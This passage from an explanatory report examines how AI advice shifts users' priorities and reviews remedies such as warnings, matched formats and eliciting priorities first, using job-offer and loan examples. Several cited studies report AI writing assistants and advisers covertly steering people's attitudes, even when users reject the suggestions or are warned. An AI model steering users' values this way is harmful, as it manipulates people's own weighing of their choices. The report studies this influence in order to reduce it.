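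Other researchers worry about a loss of variety. Teng and colleagues, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, fear that people's reasoning will come to match the views that AI systems generate. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that assistants may make their users more alike if the assistants are all alike, but may push individuals towards increasingly eccentric values if they agree with whatever each user says.

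Personalised assistants may not solve the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports a simulation in which an assistant that closely follows its model of a user's values pulls the user back towards the values they held when it formed that model. For example, an assistant could keep bringing up salary with the job seeker in their forties because they cared about it in their twenties.

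In a loan office, some uniformity is desirable, because it is unfair for an applicant's chances to depend on which official they get. But when officials err in different directions, their errors may offset each other and keep the programme as a whole near the balance that the law intended. A score that shifts all the officials in the same direction moves the whole programme away from that balance, and they are less likely to notice because their colleagues have shifted too.

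### When advice restores a neglected value

The same kind of shift can also be an improvement. Suppose the job seeker has been thinking about almost nothing except salary, and acts as if an evening hour were worth $1,333. An assistant asks who they usually have dinner with. They realise they had left their children's bedtimes out of the decision, start to value the hour at $2,000 and take Job B. This shift is the same size as the one in the original case and also comes from a change of emphasis. Such oversights are common, as Bond and colleagues found with business students.

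Most of the standards distinguish these cases. The person is likely to say "I'd forgotten about that", which is a stronger endorsement than accepting a new rate because they are recognising a priority they already had. A question about dinner is open and encourages reflection, as a nutrition label does. An adviser can also direct someone's attention to a value without fixing how much it should count. Nguyen's example is a friend who taught him to hear what was exciting in jazz and hoped that he would eventually love it in his own way.

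The claim that a value was neglected still needs evidence, because an adviser could say that about any value. An investigator can check whether people choose the value from a full list of considerations and rank it highly, ideally before they see any advice. Reminding them of the other considerations with equal care also helps. If the price of an evening hour stays near $2,000 after a matching reminder about pensions and rent, the assistant probably corrected an oversight. If the price falls back at once, the question about dinner may have raised it only because it was the most recent thing they had read.

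This possibility also complicates the loan case. Limiting defaults is one of the programme's legitimate aims, so the score might have led officials to give due weight to something they were neglecting, or it might have led them to neglect the households the programme exists to help. The fall in the cut-off from 67% to 50% is consistent with both, and the investigator can decide between them only by finding out how the programme was meant to balance the two aims.

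## Changing the advice to protect the user's priorities

A developer who finds an objectionable shift in users' priorities can warn users about it or change the advice. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, but they have mostly measured attitudes, trust or satisfaction. The best evidence about trade-offs concerns matching formats and reference points, and it comes from experiments that didn't use a chat assistant.

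| Change | What it acts on | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Awareness of the influence | Attitudes, beliefs, errors |
| Ask for priorities first | Weights the user has not yet worked out | Quality of later reasoning, users' impressions |
| Give competing attributes the same format | Ease of comparison | Choices, and so weights |
| Add reference points | Evaluability | Prices and ratings, which mix weights with beliefs |
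| Name what the analysis leaves out | Attributes with no weight at all | How many objectives people recognise on a list |
| Keep forecasts apart from the decision | Confusion between what will happen and what matters | Decisions at a given perceived risk, reliance on the tool |
| Respond to the user's reasoning | The pull of a recommendation | Investment portfolios, confidence, satisfaction, choice of adviser |

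### Warnings

A warning is the easiest remedy because the advice itself doesn't have to change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by an overlapping team, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, slanted suggestions moved attitudes to standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

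In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they started writing that the suggestions were biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither message reduced the shift.

Warnings have had larger effects in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by 0.86 among people who had read a strong warning that the model was biased against their party. Those people argued back more, but they also trusted AI less and kept more of their mistaken beliefs, so the warning made accurate information less persuasive.

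In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants diagnosed an invented disease from the colour of cells in tissue samples. Warnings made them less likely to copy the AI's systematic mistakes, but participants who had the AI's help and a warning still made more errors than those who worked alone.

Participants in the medical task had a clear rule for checking each suggestion, and those who talked with ChatGPT had an argument to dispute. People using the writing assistant had neither, which may be why the warnings failed. A reply that merely dwells on pay is more like the writing assistant's suggestions, because every statement in it can be true. None of these experiments measured trade-offs, but based on their results, developers have little reason to rely on a warning alone.

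### Asking for priorities first

An assistant could ask what the user cares about before it shows any analysis. The user would then have a record of their original priorities and could notice if these changed.

In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar order of work on people writing essays. One group could not see the AI until they had submitted their own position and a short outline. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, record a disagreement and rewrite the text themselves. Another group used the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. After 15 to 20 minutes, everyone wrote a second essay unaided. The group that had used the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on reasoning than the group without AI, on a seven-point scale. The group that had written first did not score lower than the group without AI.

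The result is encouraging, but it concerns the quality of people's reasoning, not their priorities. The group that wrote first also did more work throughout, so forming their own position early may not be what helped them.

Asking first can fail because people may improvise their answers. Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*, argue that the criteria people first state often have little to do with what they care about, and that people discover their criteria by comparing real options. Their tool, InDecision, therefore uses options to draw criteria out:

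1. The user describes the decision and what they are looking for.
2. A language model generates eight options, some meant to challenge those criteria, and the user keeps three.
3. The tool suggests up to six criteria that might explain the selection. The user ranks them, deletes some or adds others, and chooses between possible meanings of each.
4. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

Castañeda and colleagues piloted the tool with 11 people who each faced an important decision. Users thought of new criteria while looking at the options, but had forgotten most of them by the time the tool asked. Some who had seen only two possibilities found useful ones in between. Others couldn't tell whether the questions were meant to help them think or to give the model information. The pilots had no comparison group and did not measure whether the final criteria matched people's later choices.

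Generated options could also shift the user's priorities, which is the problem they are meant to solve. If the eight jobs differ much more in salary than in hours, salary will stand out. Direct questions carry a similar risk, since shoppers gave more weight to the tent attributes that a recommendation agent had asked about. An assistant should therefore start with an open question and name specific attributes only later.

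### Matching formats and adding reference points

Showing both attributes in the same format is the remedy with the most direct support. In the promotion experiment by Chang and colleagues, choices shifted clearly only when the two attributes were in different formats. Slowing people down did not work as a substitute. In a supplementary experiment, Chang and colleagues made participants wait ten seconds and added tick marks to the bars so that anyone could read off the values, but participants still gave extra weight to the attribute shown as numbers.

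Some attributes have no accurate measure. If nobody has measured dignity, an assistant comparing care homes would have no basis for rating one "8.2 for dignity". Relatives might still rely on that score as much as on the monthly fee, because it would be just as easy to compare. The assistant could instead report a real count that bears on dignity, such as how often inspectors saw staff knock before entering a room. It should also say that this measures only part of what relatives mean by dignity.

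Putting both attributes in words avoids false precision, but "moderate fees" is little use to a family on a budget. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, quotes them as advising whoever presents the options in such cases to stress the magnitude of anything they can't quantify. A doctor might give the figure for life expectancy and also describe how a treatment would affect the patient's ordinary day. The experiments didn't test this advice. Chang and colleagues leave open whether making words and pictures easier to compare would reduce the extra weight people give to numbers. A vivid description could also overstate what it describes and steer people toward one option.

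Reference points help when users can read a number but can't judge it, like the exam scores in the study by Hsee and colleagues. If the advice explains only one attribute, however, that attribute gains weight over the others. Reference points also can't replace matching formats. The hotel customers in Chang and colleagues' experiment knew the full range of prices and ratings but still favoured whichever attribute was shown as a number.

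The choice of reference point also affects how good an option looks. Six free evening hours a week looks poor next to a friend's 15 but generous next to a junior doctor's two. Giving the usual range for every attribute leaves the assistant less room to slant the comparison, though someone still has to decide which jobs count as usual.

### Naming what is missing

No tool covers everything that matters to a decision. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "unobservables" for factors outside a model's data, such as a family's complicated background in a social work case. An assistant that names these factors gives the user a chance to include them in the decision.

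Mentioning missing factors could work, since the business students recognised many more objectives on a list than they had thought of themselves. But people can recognise an objective without giving it weight. In the study of coffee and hotels, a plain sentence about sustainability left choices essentially unchanged, and a closing line such as "family matters too" may have as little effect. Asking the user whether a missing factor would change the decision should work better, because they have to weigh it to answer, but that needs testing.

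An assistant that names every consideration can make the important ones easy to miss. If a reply about two jobs lists 20 further considerations, a user may skim past the one about their children. One investor in the study by Reicherts and colleagues admitted to reading only the headlines of an AI's recommendations and drawing a conclusion from those. Naming two or three omissions and offering the rest on request would be safer, although the assistant would then have to judge which ones matter most.

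### Keeping forecasts apart from the decision

A forecast gives the likely outcome, and people still have to decide how much that outcome matters. Leaving out a recommendation does not fully separate the forecast from that decision. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, participants who saw a risk score with no recommendation were harsher at the same perceived risk than those who did not, though not necessarily because their priorities had changed.

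An agency could separate the steps more firmly by setting its cut-off before anyone sees a score. If it treats a default as half as bad as refusing a sound borrower, the cut-off would be a 67% risk of default, and its form could show that figure beside an applicant's 55% risk. An official who wanted to refuse the loan would then have to give a reason other than risk. This would make it harder for officials to change the policy without saying so, but it could also make them slower to notice what the score leaves out about an applicant, and a badly chosen cut-off would affect every applicant.

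An assistant can supply individual users with facts and leave the weighing to them. Reicherts and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which pilots had to divert to another airport. A tool that pointed out constraints at nearby airports led to less overreliance than one that recommended an airport, and pilots accepted it more readily. These results concern trust and reliance, so they don't show whether pilots gave the highlighted constraints more weight.

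### Responding to the user's reasoning

Reicherts and colleagues tested this approach on 21 people, most of them experienced investors, who built a portfolio of funds for an imaginary cautious investor. Each person used two assistants in random order. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when the user pressed a button. ExtendAI asked users to write out a plan and their reasons for it, then added its comments to their text in bold. The researchers instructed it to point out gaps without recommending particular funds.

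| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Felt confident before seeing the results | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the results | 67% | 43% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

Portfolios became somewhat better spread across countries with ExtendAI, and slightly better spread across sectors with RecommendAI. The sample is small and the researchers ran no significance tests, so these differences may be due to chance. The extra time needed is clearer. One participant admitted looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and another said that people who believe strongly in their plan will treat the feedback as noise.

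*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on the same experiment, suggests offering help while the user has a rough idea but is still working out the pros and cons. A recommendation before then may anchor them, and feedback afterward may come too late to matter.

The experiment can't show whether ExtendAI protected anyone's priorities. Participants were investing for someone else, whom the brief described as cautious. ExtendAI also had instructions to comment on diversification and volatility, so it may have given those attributes extra weight while appearing only to build on the user's own thinking.

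People seem to like advice that starts from their own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a values questionnaire, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In 40% of their choices, participants said they would consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. They chose the adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. For someone who puts friends above achievement, the most popular adviser might recommend skipping a friend's birthday to prepare for work, on the grounds that overstretching yourself is bad for the friendship.

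This November 2026 study does not show that people want disagreement. Park and colleagues inferred each person's "own" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do, so some participants may have agreed with the recommendation. All the choices were hypothetical, and the preference faded when participants picked advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies.

More importantly, liking an adviser's reasons doesn't mean that the advice has left a person's priorities unchanged. In the experiment by Rahman, Cowan and Desai, the AI that tailored its emphasis to each person's values changed the most stock rankings. An adviser that appeals to the user's values while arguing for the opposite choice could be unusually persuasive.

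### An invented before and after

The following invented replies are about the two job offers. The first resembles the reply that led the person to take Job A.

**Before**

> Job A pays $72,000 and Job B pays $60,000, a difference of $1,000 a month, or $60,000 over five years. Job A also offers better prospects, but Job B leaves a good amount of time for family, which matters too.

In the revised version, the assistant first asks what the person wants from the next few years, then how much extra annual pay would make up for losing one free evening hour a week. Suppose the person wants to eat with their children but would feel foolish turning down the money, and guesses $2,000.

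**After**

> Job A pays $72,000 and leaves 6 free evening hours a week, while Job B pays $60,000 and leaves 14. Similar jobs pay $55,000 to $80,000 and leave 0 to 15 hours. You want to eat with your children, and 6 hours is about two evenings a week, while 14 is nearly five. You'd also feel foolish turning down the money. Job A pays $12,000 more a year, or $1,500 for each weekly hour you'd give up. You guessed that each of those hours is worth $2,000 a year to you, which puts Job B ahead. Job A would be ahead if the value were below $1,500. Does $2,000 still seem right? By the employers' figures, about 30% of people in Job A and 20% in Job B get a promotion within three years. How much that matters is up to you. This comparison leaves out your commute and your future colleagues. Would either change your mind?

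The revised reply takes more effort to read and depends on the person's guess. It includes the break-even price so that they can see how much the advice depends on that guess, and repeats the question in case they made up their answer on the spot.

The question about price may favour Job A. In the casino experiments, people gave more weight to amounts of money when they had to name a price. The developer could ask half the users how much extra pay a year would make up for losing one hour a week, and the other half how many hours a week they would give up for $12,000 a year. Someone who answers $2,000 to the first question should answer six to the second. If the second group's answers imply a much higher value for an hour, the wording of the question is changing the weights before the assistant gives any advice.
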